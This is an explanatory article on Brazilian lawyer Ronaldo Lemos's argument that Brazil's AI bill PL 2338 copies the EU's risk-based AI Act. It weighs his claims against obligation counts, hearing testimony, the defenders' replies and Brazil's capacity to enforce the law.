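# Ronaldo Lemos on whether Brazil should adopt the European Union's risk-based AI law

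## Who is Ronaldo Lemos, and what is the European model he is judging?

Ronaldo Lemos (born 1976) is a Brazilian lawyer who specialises in technology policy. He is a director of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), which he helped found, and an originator of the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law. In 2024 he publicly criticised Brazil's proposed general AI law, Bill 2338 of 2023 (PL 2338), because he thought its drafters were copying the European Union's AI Act. Both texts are risk-based, meaning that they sort uses of AI by the harm they could do and set stricter duties for the riskier ones. Lemos accepts that a Brazilian law should deal with risk, but he objects that Brazil took Europe's obligations and left out the measures that would help its own economy compete.

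### Career and affiliations

Lemos told senators at a 2024 hearing that he had come up with the idea for the Marco Civil, managed its public consultation and worked for its passage through Congress, according to the Senate's verbatim record (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). President Dilma Rousseff signed it in April 2014. Lemos judges PL 2338 against that experience, looking at both how Congress has drafted the bill and how much of it is Brazilian.

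He also co-created Brazil's national plan for the "internet of things" (2018), according to the Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members*. He teaches at Rio de Janeiro State University's law school, is a partner at the law firm Rennó Penteado Sampaio Advogados, and writes a weekly column on law and technology for *Folha de S.Paulo*, one of the country's most widely read newspapers. He has served on the boards of the Mozilla Foundation and of Access Now, a digital rights group.

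Lemos's seat on the Oversight Board is his most relevant affiliation for an argument about technology regulation. Meta, then called Facebook, created the Board to decide appeals over what people may post on its platforms. In his 12 May column *Facebook’s Oversight Board* (2020), Lemos said he was one of its first 20 members. The Oversight Board (2023) renewed 17 of the members appointed in 2020 for a second term from 1 April 2023, and members may serve up to three three-year terms. A second term would therefore have ended in spring 2026. The Board still listed Lemos in late April 2026, and Tech Policy Press called him a member in July on its contributor page, *Ronaldo Lemos*, so he had probably begun a third term.

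Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, and MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* put its latest contribution at $13 million. Before the Senate voted on PL 2338, the left-wing news outlet Brasil de Fato named Meta, Google and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) among the bill's opponents. Meta's link to Lemos is indirect, since Board members contract with the Board and Meta cannot remove them. In an undated interview, the Oversight Board's *Board Member Spotlight*, he recommended the Board's design as a model for overseeing AI, so he does not oppose outside scrutiny of technology companies.

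### How the AI Act works

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties take effect in stages, with those for high-risk systems among the last. The Act belongs to a much larger body of EU law on platforms, data, competition and consumer protection. ITS Rio's *Árvore Regulatória na União Europeia* (2024) compares this body of law to a tree, with the AI rules as one of its connected parts.

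Summaries of the Act usually distinguish four levels of risk.

| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with medical and safety exceptions | Ban |
| High | Recruitment software; credit scoring of individuals; emergency patient triage | Checks before sale and duties during use |
| Limited | Chatbots; deepfakes | Duty to tell people that they face a machine or artificial content |
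| Minimal | Spam filters; most AI in video games | No specific duties |

The risk level depends mainly on how the AI is used, so a hospital and a game studio could build on the same model and face very different obligations. A separate chapter places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

Under the Act, a company that sells software to rank patients as they arrive at an emergency department is a "provider", and the hospital that uses it is a "deployer". The provider first has to classify its product. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and emergency patient triage is one of those uses. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, recommended a similar exemption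 to Brazil's senators at the 2024 hearing. The triage company could hardly use the Act's exemption, because it excludes systems that profile individuals, and ranking people by their state of health is a form of profiling.

The provider must then run a risk management process for as long as the product is in use. It must identify and reduce foreseeable failures, such as ranking a stroke patient with unusual symptoms too low. The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the patients the hospital will see, and the provider must check them for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. It must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and give the hospital instructions that state how accurate the system is and where it fails. A nurse or doctor must be able to understand the ranking well enough to override it. The system must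 also meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Before the sale, the product must pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets these requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out this check itself. But triage software often also counts as a medical device, and EU medical-device law may then require an outside body to be involved. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. After the sale, the provider monitors the system's performance and reports serious incidents to the authorities.

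The hospital must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to supervise the system and keep the logs. A public hospital must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using the system. If a decision based on the ranking significantly affects a patient, the patient can ask the hospital to explain what part the system played.

Enforcement is mostly national. Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, which can demand documents, order corrections and take a product off the market. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties. (Small companies pay the lower of the two amounts.)

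### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The rules spread in two ways.

Companies may change their products everywhere to meet one market's rules, because making one version is cheaper than making two. Apple gave the iPhone a USB-C port worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU requirement for a common charger. Similarly, a company that sells triage software in both Germany and Brazil might build one version, to the European standard. Brazilian hospitals would then receive the European safeguards without a vote by Brazil's Congress.

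The other route is for legislatures to write similar rules into their own law. Brazil did this with its 2018 data protection law, which follows much of the structure of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Domestic companies then have to follow those rules even if they sell nothing in Europe.

Lemos objects to this legislative route, so a victory for him would have a limited effect. If Congress dropped PL 2338, a Brazilian company that wanted European customers would still have to comply with the AI Act, which applies to anyone who places a system on the EU market. Rejecting the bill would spare the companies that serve only Brazil. There is also a dispute over whether the bill is an example of the Brussels effect at all. *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* (Mendes and Kira, 2023) contrasts Brazil's approach with that idea and describes a country seeking its own path.

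### PL 2338 from the jurists' commission to the Chamber

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies approved an AI bill, 21/20, in 2021. In 2022 the Senate appointed a commission of jurists to draft a replacement. New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice noted that critics had faulted the earlier bill for giving little weight to public input, and that the jurists took precautions to be more open. The commission's rapporteur was Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília. She is thus a participant in the dispute over the Brussels effect, and she has continued to defend the replacement bill, notably in a *Folha* article with two colleagues (Bioni, Mendes and Almeida, 2025).

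Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the jurists' text as PL 2338 in May 2023. A temporary Senate committee, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, rewrote it several times. The April 2024 rewrite prompted Lemos's first detailed objections. By his account, the public had 14 days, from 24 April to 8 May, to comment on a draft that was 66% new.

The committee approved a later version on 5 December 2024 (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024, *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*). The full Senate passed it five days later under an urgency procedure. The bill had drawn almost 200 amendments before the committee approved it (Brasil de Fato, 2024), and senators were still filing new ones on the day of the floor vote, including number 244 in the Senado Federal's register.

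Like the AI Act, the bill bans some systems, which it classes as "excessive risk", and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk ones. It also provides for regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies test products under relaxed rules. Unlike the AI Act, it gives a prominent place to the rights of people affected by AI systems. They are entitled to know that they are dealing with AI and to be protected from unlawful discrimination. If the system is high-risk, they can also ask for an explanation, contest the decision and seek human review.

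The Chamber of Deputies sent the bill to a special committee. In May 2025, the politics news site Congresso em Foco reported that Luísa Canziani would chair the committee and Aguinaldo Ribeiro would be rapporteur. The research and advocacy organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 public hearings held by the committee between 20 May and 30 September 2025. The federal government added a companion bill to create a national system of AI regulation and governance, and Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected the Chamber to consider it alongside PL 2338.

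On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out holding the vote that week. Ribeiro had not finished his text and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first, Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Motta had a practical reason, because any changes the deputies make send the bill back to the senators. By mid-July Congress had put the matter off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

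The bill was still in the Chamber on 1 October 2026, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado Notícias, 2026). Its status in November and early December is unconfirmed. On 24 November the Chamber postponed a vote on a different bill, on digital markets (Altoé, *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais*, 2026). Brazil will have no general AI statute unless the Chamber and the Senate agree on a text and the president signs it. Meanwhile, companies work under existing data protection, consumer and sector-specific laws.

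### Where Lemos set out his view

Most of what Lemos has put on record about the European model is in two documents from 2024. The earlier is *Brazil Can Shine Bright with Artificial Intelligence at the G20* (2024), a *Folha* column that ITS Rio posted in English on 14 May, six days after the short consultation closed. Brazil held the G20 presidency that year and had made AI regulation a theme of its digital agenda. Lemos compared this unfavourably with India's presidency the year before, which had promoted public digital platforms and, he thought, left a deep impression. Brazil, he wrote, would be presenting a law "heavily influenced by the European model". He cited a Digital Innovation Movement study that traced about a third of the law's provisions to the European framework and classed 95% of the text as obligations or bureaucracy. He asked for a three-month consultation and a new, original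 draft.

The longer statement is his testimony by video link to the Senate committee on 4 September 2024. Senator Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-chair, had requested the hearing, which was on self-regulation and good practices, and had invited Lemos. Pontes wanted a leaner law and had proposed an alternative text that scored each risk from 1 to 5 for probability and for impact, a method he took from fields such as civil aviation. The scores would be set out in a table that a mixed commission would revise periodically.

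Lemos was the fourth of five speakers. The others were Lang; Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer; Matthew Reisman of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, which works on data policy; and Christina Aires of the CNI. All five wanted changes to the draft, and Aires, who spoke last, said she agreed with everything she had heard. No one on the panel defended the bill, so no one there tested Lemos's account of European law.

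He was more positive about the AI Act there than his column might suggest, calling it important and well made. He objected to Brazil committing itself to copying the law, especially to copying the rules on risk without the part meant to make Europe competitive. He compared the result to a football team with only defenders.

Both statements predate the Senate's vote. The column was about the April 2024 draft and the testimony was about a later one, so neither is a reliable description of the text the Chamber received in December.

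Lemos has said much less since then, at least about the federal bill. In May 2025 he wrote a *Folha* column about the AI law of the state of Goiás, which he had helped to design. The one-line summary of the column in Ground News' *Goiás Approves the 1st Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) praises an original model suited to the country's capacities and interests, which is close to what he had asked of the Senate the year before. This suggests that his views have not changed, but a short summary of a column about a different law is not enough to establish whether he has changed his mind about PL 2338.

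## Is Brazil's bill a copy of the European law?

In September 2024 Lemos told senators that PL 2338 was in practice copying the *matriz* (template or mould) of the European model, according to the Senado Federal's record. He contrasted the bill with the Marco Civil, which he said Brazil had built around its own needs and had not copied from anywhere.

He has a good case if "template" means the general design. Both texts sort uses of AI by risk and divide responsibility between the developer of a system and the organisation that uses it. Both also have separate rules for general-purpose models and use the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most powerful ones. Brazil's drafters might have come up with one or two of these features on their own, but probably not all of them.

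It is harder to tell how many of the detailed rules came from Europe. Lemos gave one set of figures, and his institute later published another.

### The Digital Innovation Movement's figures

In his May 2024 column, Lemos cited a study by the Digital Innovation Movement to say that a third of the bill's provisions referred to Europe and that 95% of its text was obligations or bureaucracy. He wrote that only the other 5% dealt with national competitiveness.

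He gave neither the study's title nor its method. A provision might "refer" to the European framework by repeating its wording, or only by covering the same subject. A duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot would count in the second sense but perhaps not in the first, so the choice of definition could greatly change the result.

The group is probably Movimento Inovação Digital, whose name translates that way. *Ferramentas digitais para o acompanhamento do paciente* (2023), its presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, describes it as a non-profit association with more than 180 members, including online marketplaces, financial and health technology companies, and investment funds. Many of these members would have to comply with the bill, so the association has an interest in showing that the bill is burdensome. Lemos did not say who paid for the study.

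Lemos also used the 95% figure for two different things. He first applied it to obligations and bureaucratic structures, but near the end of the column he wrote that risk dominated 95% of the text. A clause that creates an advisory committee, for example, adds to the bureaucracy without addressing any particular risk.

Obligations and competitiveness measures also overlap. The bill requires public bodies to encourage the development of Brazilian AI systems, which is both an obligation and the kind of measure Lemos wanted more of. Without the study's method, there is no way to tell whether the study counted this duty in the 95% or the 5%.

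### ITS Rio's count of obligations

ITS Rio published its list of obligations, which makes its figures easier to check. Its researchers adapted the IAPP's table of obligations under the AI Act. The IAPP is a professional association for privacy specialists. They listed each obligation in the Brazilian bill, the companies or organisations it applied to, and any similar European article.

The first edition of ITS Rio's *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2024) is dated 27 May, two weeks after Lemos's column, so it was not his source. ITS Rio updated the count in June, August and November 2024, the last time shortly before the Senate vote. ITS Rio's *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025) covers the text that the Senate sent to the Chamber.

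| Edition | Duties in PL 2338 | Duties in the AI Act | Brazilian duties on developers, deployers and distributors alike | European duties with a Brazilian parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2024 | 58 | 39 | Most | 14 |
| 11 June 2024 | 69 | 39 | Most | 13 |
| 16 August 2024 | 57 | 39 | 35 | 13 |
| 28 November 2024 | 56 | 39 | 33 | 13 |
| 23 June 2025 | 68 | 43 | 34 | Not counted |

The August edition, which was current when Lemos testified, used the draft of 4 July 2024. It counted 39 duties in the European law, of which 38 fell on developers and 12 on distributors. Of the 57 it counted in the Brazilian draft, 35 fell on developers, distributors and the organizations using the systems alike. A hospital that bought triage software and the dealer that sold it would therefore have shared many more duties with the developer than they would in Europe.

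These figures do not fit a plain copy. Only 13 of the European duties had a Brazilian parallel, and those 13 would account for less than a quarter of Brazil's 57 duties. ITS Rio's "third" is the share of European duties that reappeared in Brazil's bill, while the "third" in Lemos's column is the share of Brazilian provisions that referred to Europe.

The totals are rough, however. The August table has only 56 entries, 33 of which apply to all three groups. ITS Rio gave those same totals in November for largely the same list, so the small drop between the two editions probably reflects corrected arithmetic rather than a less demanding bill. Both editions also count as duties the criteria for classifying uses as high-risk, and both list one article on energy efficiency twice.

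Much of the later increase to 68 came from counting in more detail. ITS Rio split Article 18, on the governance of high-risk systems, into four entries in August 2024 and 13 in June 2025. Its total for the EU AI Act also rose over the same period, from 39 to 43, although the EU had not amended the law.

ITS Rio probably counted too few parallels. It found no European match for the bill's duty to label AI-generated content, but the AI Act has one. ITS Rio also left the bill's right to an explanation without a match, and paired the AI Act's equivalent right with a Brazilian duty to inform people in advance. Correcting these matches would make the bill look more European, though it would still contain many duties that the AI Act lacks.

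A comparison of two statutes also leaves out the rest of European law. The August table lists no European parallel for the right to contest a decision, but the EU's data protection regulation already lets people contest many decisions that a machine makes alone. ITS Rio itself warned in its report on the EU's "regulatory tree" that the AI Act can be understood only alongside the laws around it. The gap between 57 and 39 is therefore a poor measure of how much more a company would have to do in Brazil than in Europe.

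### Obligations without their exceptions

A list of duties also leaves out the exceptions to them. Luis Fernando Prado, the lawyer who spoke before Lemos at the hearing, said that Brazil had in some places imported Europe's obligations without the exceptions, which in his view made the bill stricter than the European law.

His first example was testing. The draft applied to systems still under test, so regulators could have penalised a company for errors that tests exist to find. Prado pointed the senators to Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. (The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as a trial on actual patients.)

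His second example was open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. The AI Act exempts many systems released under open-source licences, but the Brazilian draft had no equivalent exemption. The European exemption is narrower than Prado's brief remark might suggest, since it does not cover high-risk systems, systems subject to transparency duties, or banned practices. An open-source program for ranking emergency patients would have to meet the high-risk rules in Europe too.

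Prado also objected to duties that Brazil had added. Under the July draft, developers and deployers had to assess the risk of every AI system, however trivial, and keep the record for five years. He expected almost all software to contain AI before long, and thought companies would need a special department to handle the paperwork. He opposed publishing the conclusions of impact assessments because they could reveal weaknesses to attackers.

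These objections are stronger evidence than the raw totals because each identifies a specific difference in the law. But they concern the July draft, which the committee revised again before the December vote. ITS Rio's June 2025 list still includes duties to document a preliminary risk assessment and to publish the conclusions of impact assessments. The list covers only duties, so it does not show whether senators added the exceptions for testing and open-source systems.

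### Rights, copyright and liability

The bill differs most from the AI Act in the rights it gives people affected by AI systems. Article 5 of the bill lists rights that apply to every AI system, including a right to privacy, and Article 6 lists rights that apply only to high-risk systems. The AI Act mostly regulates what companies must do, and its main individual right is the right to an explanation of certain decisions made using high-risk systems.

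Courtney Lang, who represented technology companies at the hearing, wanted both articles removed. She argued that they were written as if every stage of an AI system's life posed significant risks to human rights, when most of the danger arises in use. Companies might also have to collect more personal data to honour the rights. She preferred to include the protections in the duties of developers of high-risk systems, which would have brought the bill closer to the European design. Both articles were still in the text that reached the Chamber.

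The bill also differs from the AI Act on copyright. It would require developers to disclose the protected works they used and pay the owners. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material and have a policy for complying with copyright law, but it does not create a right to payment. Brazil's version remains contentious. Congress's advisory council on the media debated payment for journalists and other content producers on 3 August 2026, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026).

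Unlike the AI Act, the bill also has a chapter on civil liability, which decides who compensates a person harmed by AI. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on the subject in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, leaving claims to national law and the EU's rules on defective products.

Brazil's original 2023 text made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable even if the victim could not prove fault. The Senate's version relies mainly on the existing Civil Code and consumer law, although judges can shift the burden of proof to help a victim. The liability chapter still departs from the AI Act, but less than the jurists first proposed.

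### The defenders' reply

Laura Schertel Mendes and two colleagues wrote in *Folha* in July 2025 that the bill was in no way a copy of the AI Act, so critics could not simply reuse complaints about the European law against it (Bioni, Mendes and Almeida, 2025, *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*). They pointed to the four substitute texts that senators had considered after public hearings.

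Although the bill was rewritten, it did not necessarily become less like the European law. ITS Rio found 14 parallels between the two in May 2024 and 13 in August, after three further drafts.

Bioni and colleagues have a better argument about how Brazil would enforce the law. Existing agencies would supervise AI in their own fields, and the data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate them. Bioni and colleagues contrasted this with the EU's new AI Office and with Spain, which created a special AI agency. The difference is real, but they overstated it, because EU countries do most of the enforcement themselves and the AI Act generally leaves banks' high-risk systems to financial supervisors.

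They also called Brazil's approach less prescriptive than that of the AI Act, which ran to more than 200 pages. This is compatible with ITS Rio's finding that Brazil had more duties, because the bill states many of them briefly. For example, it requires developers to provide documentation "in an appropriate format", while the AI Act has an annex specifying what the documentation must contain. The Brazilian wording would give companies more freedom but less certainty about what a regulator would accept.

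Their description of the bill as *ex post*, or acting mainly after a system is in use, is less convincing. According to ITS Rio's 2025 list, developers and deployers of high-risk systems must assess the impact before a product goes on the market, and distributors must ensure that it meets the governance rules before it circulates. Both duties apply in advance, as the AI Act's do.

The authors compared two systems to show how the bill combines rights with risk. Software that controls irrigation on a farm would need no impact assessment, while software that decides who receives social assistance would face strict requirements. The example shows why the bill need not burden every Brazilian company, but it is weak evidence that Brazil found its own way of sorting risks, because the AI Act would also treat these two cases very differently.

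The "Texas" in their title refers to the Goiás law that Lemos helped design. They called the law a deregulation strategy to attract technology companies and denied that it was genuinely Brazilian. Each side has accused the other of importing a foreign model.

### Which claims survive in the later text?

Lemos is right that the AI Act was the template for the bill the Senate passed, which kept the risk levels, the high-risk list and the special rules for general-purpose models. But "copying" is too strong a word if it means reproducing the Act's contents. The Senate's text has its own chapters on rights and liability, a duty to pay for copyrighted works, and a different system of supervision.

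His percentages, however, describe the April 2024 draft. ITS Rio stopped counting European parallels in its 2025 edition, so it gives no updated figure for the overlap.

Whether the bill shows a Brussels effect depends on how broadly one defines the term. In its report on the regulatory tree, ITS Rio applied the term both to countries that replicate EU decisions and to those that use them as a basis. PL 2338 fits that definition even with its Brazilian additions. Bioni and colleagues argue that the bill is not a copy, but it could still fit the definition, because a country can borrow a design and write much of the law itself. Mendes and Kira's earlier account of Brazil seeking its own path is a stronger objection, but it dates from 2023, so it does not cover the Senate's later changes.

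The bill is also weak evidence that European AI rules are spreading around the world. It is a single case, and Brazil's lawyers and officials already knew European concepts from the country's data protection law. A country without that history might have started from a different template.

The Chamber could still change the balance. Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still the bill's rapporteur in late August 2026, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026), and the Chamber had not adopted its own text by 1 October. It is unlikely to add incentives for investment in data centres, a change Lemos might have welcomed. Ribeiro supports such incentives, but in June he ruled out adding them to the AI bill and asked Congress to give priority to a separate bill, as Sobreira (2026) reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva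 investimentos*.

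## Why does Lemos think the European model would not suit Brazil?

In September 2024 Lemos gave senators three reasons to doubt that Brazil resembles the EU closely enough for the EU's AI law to work well there. He said that Europe has a much larger economy, spread over many countries, and that Brazil had taken Europe's duties without its support for industry. He also said that Brazil's AI bill contradicted the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), the federal government's programme of AI investment and public uses.

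### A larger economy and many countries

In Senado Federal's *22ª reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Lemos cited Gabriele Mazzini, who helped write the AI Act and had visited Brazil some months earlier, speaking to *Folha* and other newspapers. Lemos summed up Mazzini's message as "do not copy the European model". He then immediately mentioned the EU's larger GDP, its many countries and its different dynamics, so it is unclear whether these were Mazzini's reasons or his own.

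Mazzini quit his job because he was worried about the Act's implementation and its possible effect on European competitiveness, concerns he discussed on SHIFT's podcast *Architect of the EU AI Act Expresses Concerns* (2024). This makes him an awkward source for Lemos, who praised the Act to the senators. If the Act could hurt companies in Europe too, Brazil's smaller economy is not the main reason to avoid it.

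The EU's economy is about nine times the size of Brazil's. The difference could affect what it costs companies to comply, how well the state can enforce the rules, or both, but Lemos did not say which he meant.

The argument about compliance is plausible. A company that tests and documents its triage software pays about the same whether it sells to ten hospitals or a thousand, so a company in a bigger market can spread the cost over more customers. But Brazil has more people than any EU country, and a small company in Portugal that sells only at home has fewer customers than a similar company in Brazil.

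The number of countries may matter more than Lemos's brief remark suggests. The EU passed the AI Act partly to stop its 27 members from writing 27 different laws, and tools such as the CE mark let a product approved in one country be sold in the others. Brazil already has a single national market. However, PL 2338 doesn't include the CE mark, so its drafters did not copy everything Europe needed to maintain a single market.

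Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Politecnico di Torino, disputes the premise that Brazil and Europe are so different. According to a summary of a talk on his university page, the laws are similar because Brazilian legal culture is close to Europe's and because foreign companies dominate the AI industry in both places. He considers it a neo-colonialist misreading to attribute the similarity to the EU's economic influence.

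Lemos's point about foreign companies only partly supports the bill's defenders. Many of the bill's duties would fall on large foreign developers, and those that sell in Europe must prepare for similar duties anyway. But the bill also places many duties on organisations that use AI, and most of those in Brazil are Brazilian.

### Could the ANPD enforce the bill?

Lemos did not discuss regulators' staff, money or expertise in his 2024 column or his testimony. If he thinks Brazil's smaller economy would lead to weaker enforcement, he has left that step implicit. In an undated Rockefeller Foundation interview, *Ronaldo Lemos on the Value of Divergent Approaches to Governing AI*, he called for a model for transforming institutions so that they could use AI to promote equality. That concerns institutions' use of AI rather than their ability to regulate it.

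At the same hearing, Christina Aires of the CNI doubted that a single authority would have the staff or money to regulate everyone. She wanted the agency with the most expertise in each field to take the lead. Matthew Reisman, another witness, added that regulators would need to learn about AI.

The bill already divides much of the work between existing agencies and the data protection authority, the ANPD, in a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA). The health regulator, Anvisa, would probably oversee triage software, while the ANPD would coordinate the system and handle uses that no other agency covers.

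The ANPD might also set guidelines that the other agencies must follow. Without them, a company could face two regulators that disagree about the same product. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota tecnica Sistema nacional de governanca e regulacao de IA* (2025) discusses how such a power would fit with a merely residual role.

The Senate's text also has a constitutional problem. It gave the ANPD new responsibilities on the Senate's own initiative, but only the executive may propose laws that create public bodies or add to their spending. According to the law firm Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*, the government sent its companion bill in December 2025 to fix this possible flaw.

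It is harder to say whether the ANPD could do the job. The government created it without extra spending or a permanent staff of its own, according to Souza's (2024) undergraduate thesis on its workforce and budget. Its legal position has since improved. A provisional measure turned it into a regulatory agency in 2025, and Congress made the change permanent with Law 15.352 of 25 February 2026, according to the ANPD's review of its plans.

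ANPD's workload has also grown. In 2025 the government made the agency responsible for protecting children's rights online. By that October, its rule-making staff had concluded that it needed to revise the regulatory agenda its board had approved the previous December, according to ANPD's *Balanço agenda regulatória 2025-2026* (2025). Natalia Paiva said in Inter-American Dialogue's *Q&A with Natalia Paiva* that the agency's expertise, budget and headcount needed to keep pace with its mandate.

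The ANPD still wants the role. In *PL 2338* (2024), its comments on the Senate draft, the ANPD argued that data protection spans public and private life and had prepared it to lead on AI. It may get the role even if PL 2338 fails. Grupo de Diarios América's *Brasil foca mais em risco imediato do que no ‘existencial’* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a Chamber committee approved a rival bill, 2668/2025, which would also make the ANPD the main AI regulator.

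Brazil's capacity to enforce such a law is a real concern, but the size of its economy is a poor guide to that capacity. Each EU member state has to enforce the AI Act at home, and all but Germany, France and Italy have smaller economies than Brazil. Income per person is a better measure of what a state can afford, and the EU's is roughly four times Brazil's. A poorer country could still decide to fund one agency well.

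### Europe's support for industry

Lemos's second reason was the lack of support for industry. He told the senators that Europe's measures included designated investments and agencies to follow up on them. Some of these measures are in the AI Act, but most of the funding is outside it.

| European measure | Part of the AI Act? | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandboxes | Yes | Supervised trials, with priority and generally free access for small companies |
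| Lighter procedures for small companies | Yes | Lower assessment fees and simpler technical documents |
| AI factories | No | Access to public supercomputers |
| Horizon Europe and Digital Europe | No | Grants for research and for putting technology to use |
| InvestAI (announced in 2025) | No | A plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment |

PL 2338 has sandboxes too, but Reisman told the senators that it gave companies little incentive to use them. The AI Act offers at least one incentive, because a company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith during a sandbox trial can't be given administrative fines for breaking the Act. Reisman's criticism is better evidence for Lemos's view than the general claim that Brazil left out the support, because it concerns something Europe put in the law itself.

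Brazil's counterpart to the European investment programmes is the PBIA. The government assigned the plan R$23 billion ($4.1 billion) for 2024–2028, which The Rio Times described as money for computing infrastructure and Portuguese-language models. Lemos's complaint about missing support was stronger when he made it in a May 2024 column, because the government did not launch the plan until that July. By September he was praising the plan as forward-looking and asking the Senate to integrate the bill with it.

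Brazil need not separate rules from funding as Europe does. In *Italy's AI framework*, Fragala writes that Italy's Law 132, in force since October 2025, covers both sector-specific AI rules and public investment strategies. A law can also outlast a government plan, although any investment it promises still depends on the budget.

Another difficulty for Lemos is that some Europeans think their own support for industry is too weak to be worth copying. In *AI Act, Epifani*, an interview with Feleppa (2026), Stefano Epifani, president of an Italian foundation for digital sustainability, welcomed the Act's protections but complained of too many rules from Brussels and too little investment. He thought the real problem was Europe's industrial gap with the United States and China. Lemos may be right that the EU planned to pair regulation with competitiveness, but that does not show the plan has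 worked.

### Health in the plan and in the bill

Lemos thought the PBIA and the bill contradicted each other so much that they seemed to come from different countries. He gave health as an example. The plan promotes AI in health, he said, while the bill treats health as high-risk and imposes an "absolutely excessive" regulatory burden.

Lemos told the senators that all health applications, "or a good part" of them, would be high-risk. "A good part" is closer to the bill. The Senate's final text lists systems that help with diagnoses and medical procedures if they pose a relevant risk to people's physical or mental integrity, as well as systems that set priorities for emergency medical care. These categories would cover triage software but normally not software that books appointments or orders bandages.

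Even the draft Lemos was criticising had a limit of this kind. Courtney Lang, the trade association representative on the panel, pointed out that its Article 14 exempted systems that were not decisive for a result, a decision or access to an essential service. She welcomed the exemption but wanted it clearer.

The rules for high-risk systems are still demanding. ITS Rio listed 31 duties for such systems in the text sent to the Chamber. The Senate had loosened these rules on 28 November 2024, after Lemos testified, according to Zanatta and Rielli. His phrase "absolutely excessive" therefore referred to a stricter draft.

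Promoting a use of AI does not necessarily conflict with regulating it strictly. Brazil's public health service buys vaccines for the whole country, and Anvisa still has to approve them. The two would conflict if compliance costs used up the plan's money, or if the rules stopped a project the plan was meant to fund, but Lemos named no such project.

Overlapping supervision is a more specific worry. Anvisa already regulates medical software, so a company could end up giving it similar evidence under two sets of rules, one of them shaped by the ANPD. Aires raised the general problem at the hearing, but did not apply it to health. The EU has the same problem, because it also funds medical AI and classes much of it as high-risk.

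Lemos is more persuasive when he objects to the order in which the plan and the bill were written. He would have written the plan (the PBIA) first and based the bill on it, so that Congress knew what the country wanted from AI before deciding what to restrict. But the jurists finished their text before the PBIA existed. That explains why the two documents fit together badly, a problem Congress could fix without abandoning the bill's risk levels.

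### The EU's postponement

The EU has since postponed the duties that Lemos did not want Brazil to copy. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed the start of the high-risk rules. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, the start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

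A major reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Lang had warned the senators in 2024 that the European Commission still had to give companies practical examples of high-risk and low-risk systems. The delay supports Lemos's view that Brazil should not hurry to follow Europe, since the EU, with far more money and more specialists, could not prepare in time.

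The delay is weaker evidence against the model itself, because the EU has kept the high-risk duties in the law. Nobody has yet seen those duties working in full, so neither Lemos nor the bill's defenders can cite their effects to show whether they damage companies or protect patients. Depending on the transition period Congress chooses, Brazil might have to enforce its version with little European experience to learn from.

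### India and the wider Global South

Lemos's two 2024 statements were about Brazil and did not advise other countries in the Global South. He mainly compared Brazil with India, which had used its G20 presidency to promote "digital public infrastructure", shared platforms on which agencies and companies can build services. In his column, he likened these platforms to Pix, the instant payment system of Brazil's central bank, and SUS Digital, the public health service's digital programme. He wanted Brazil to offer the G20 something equally original.

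The comparison works better as advice on diplomacy than as an argument about regulation, because neither India nor Brazil had to choose between building its own platforms and borrowing European rules. India passed a data protection law in August 2023, while it held the G20 presidency, and even critics of the EU's influence say the country has European-style data rules. Brazil launched Pix in November 2020, two months after its own European-style data protection law took effect.

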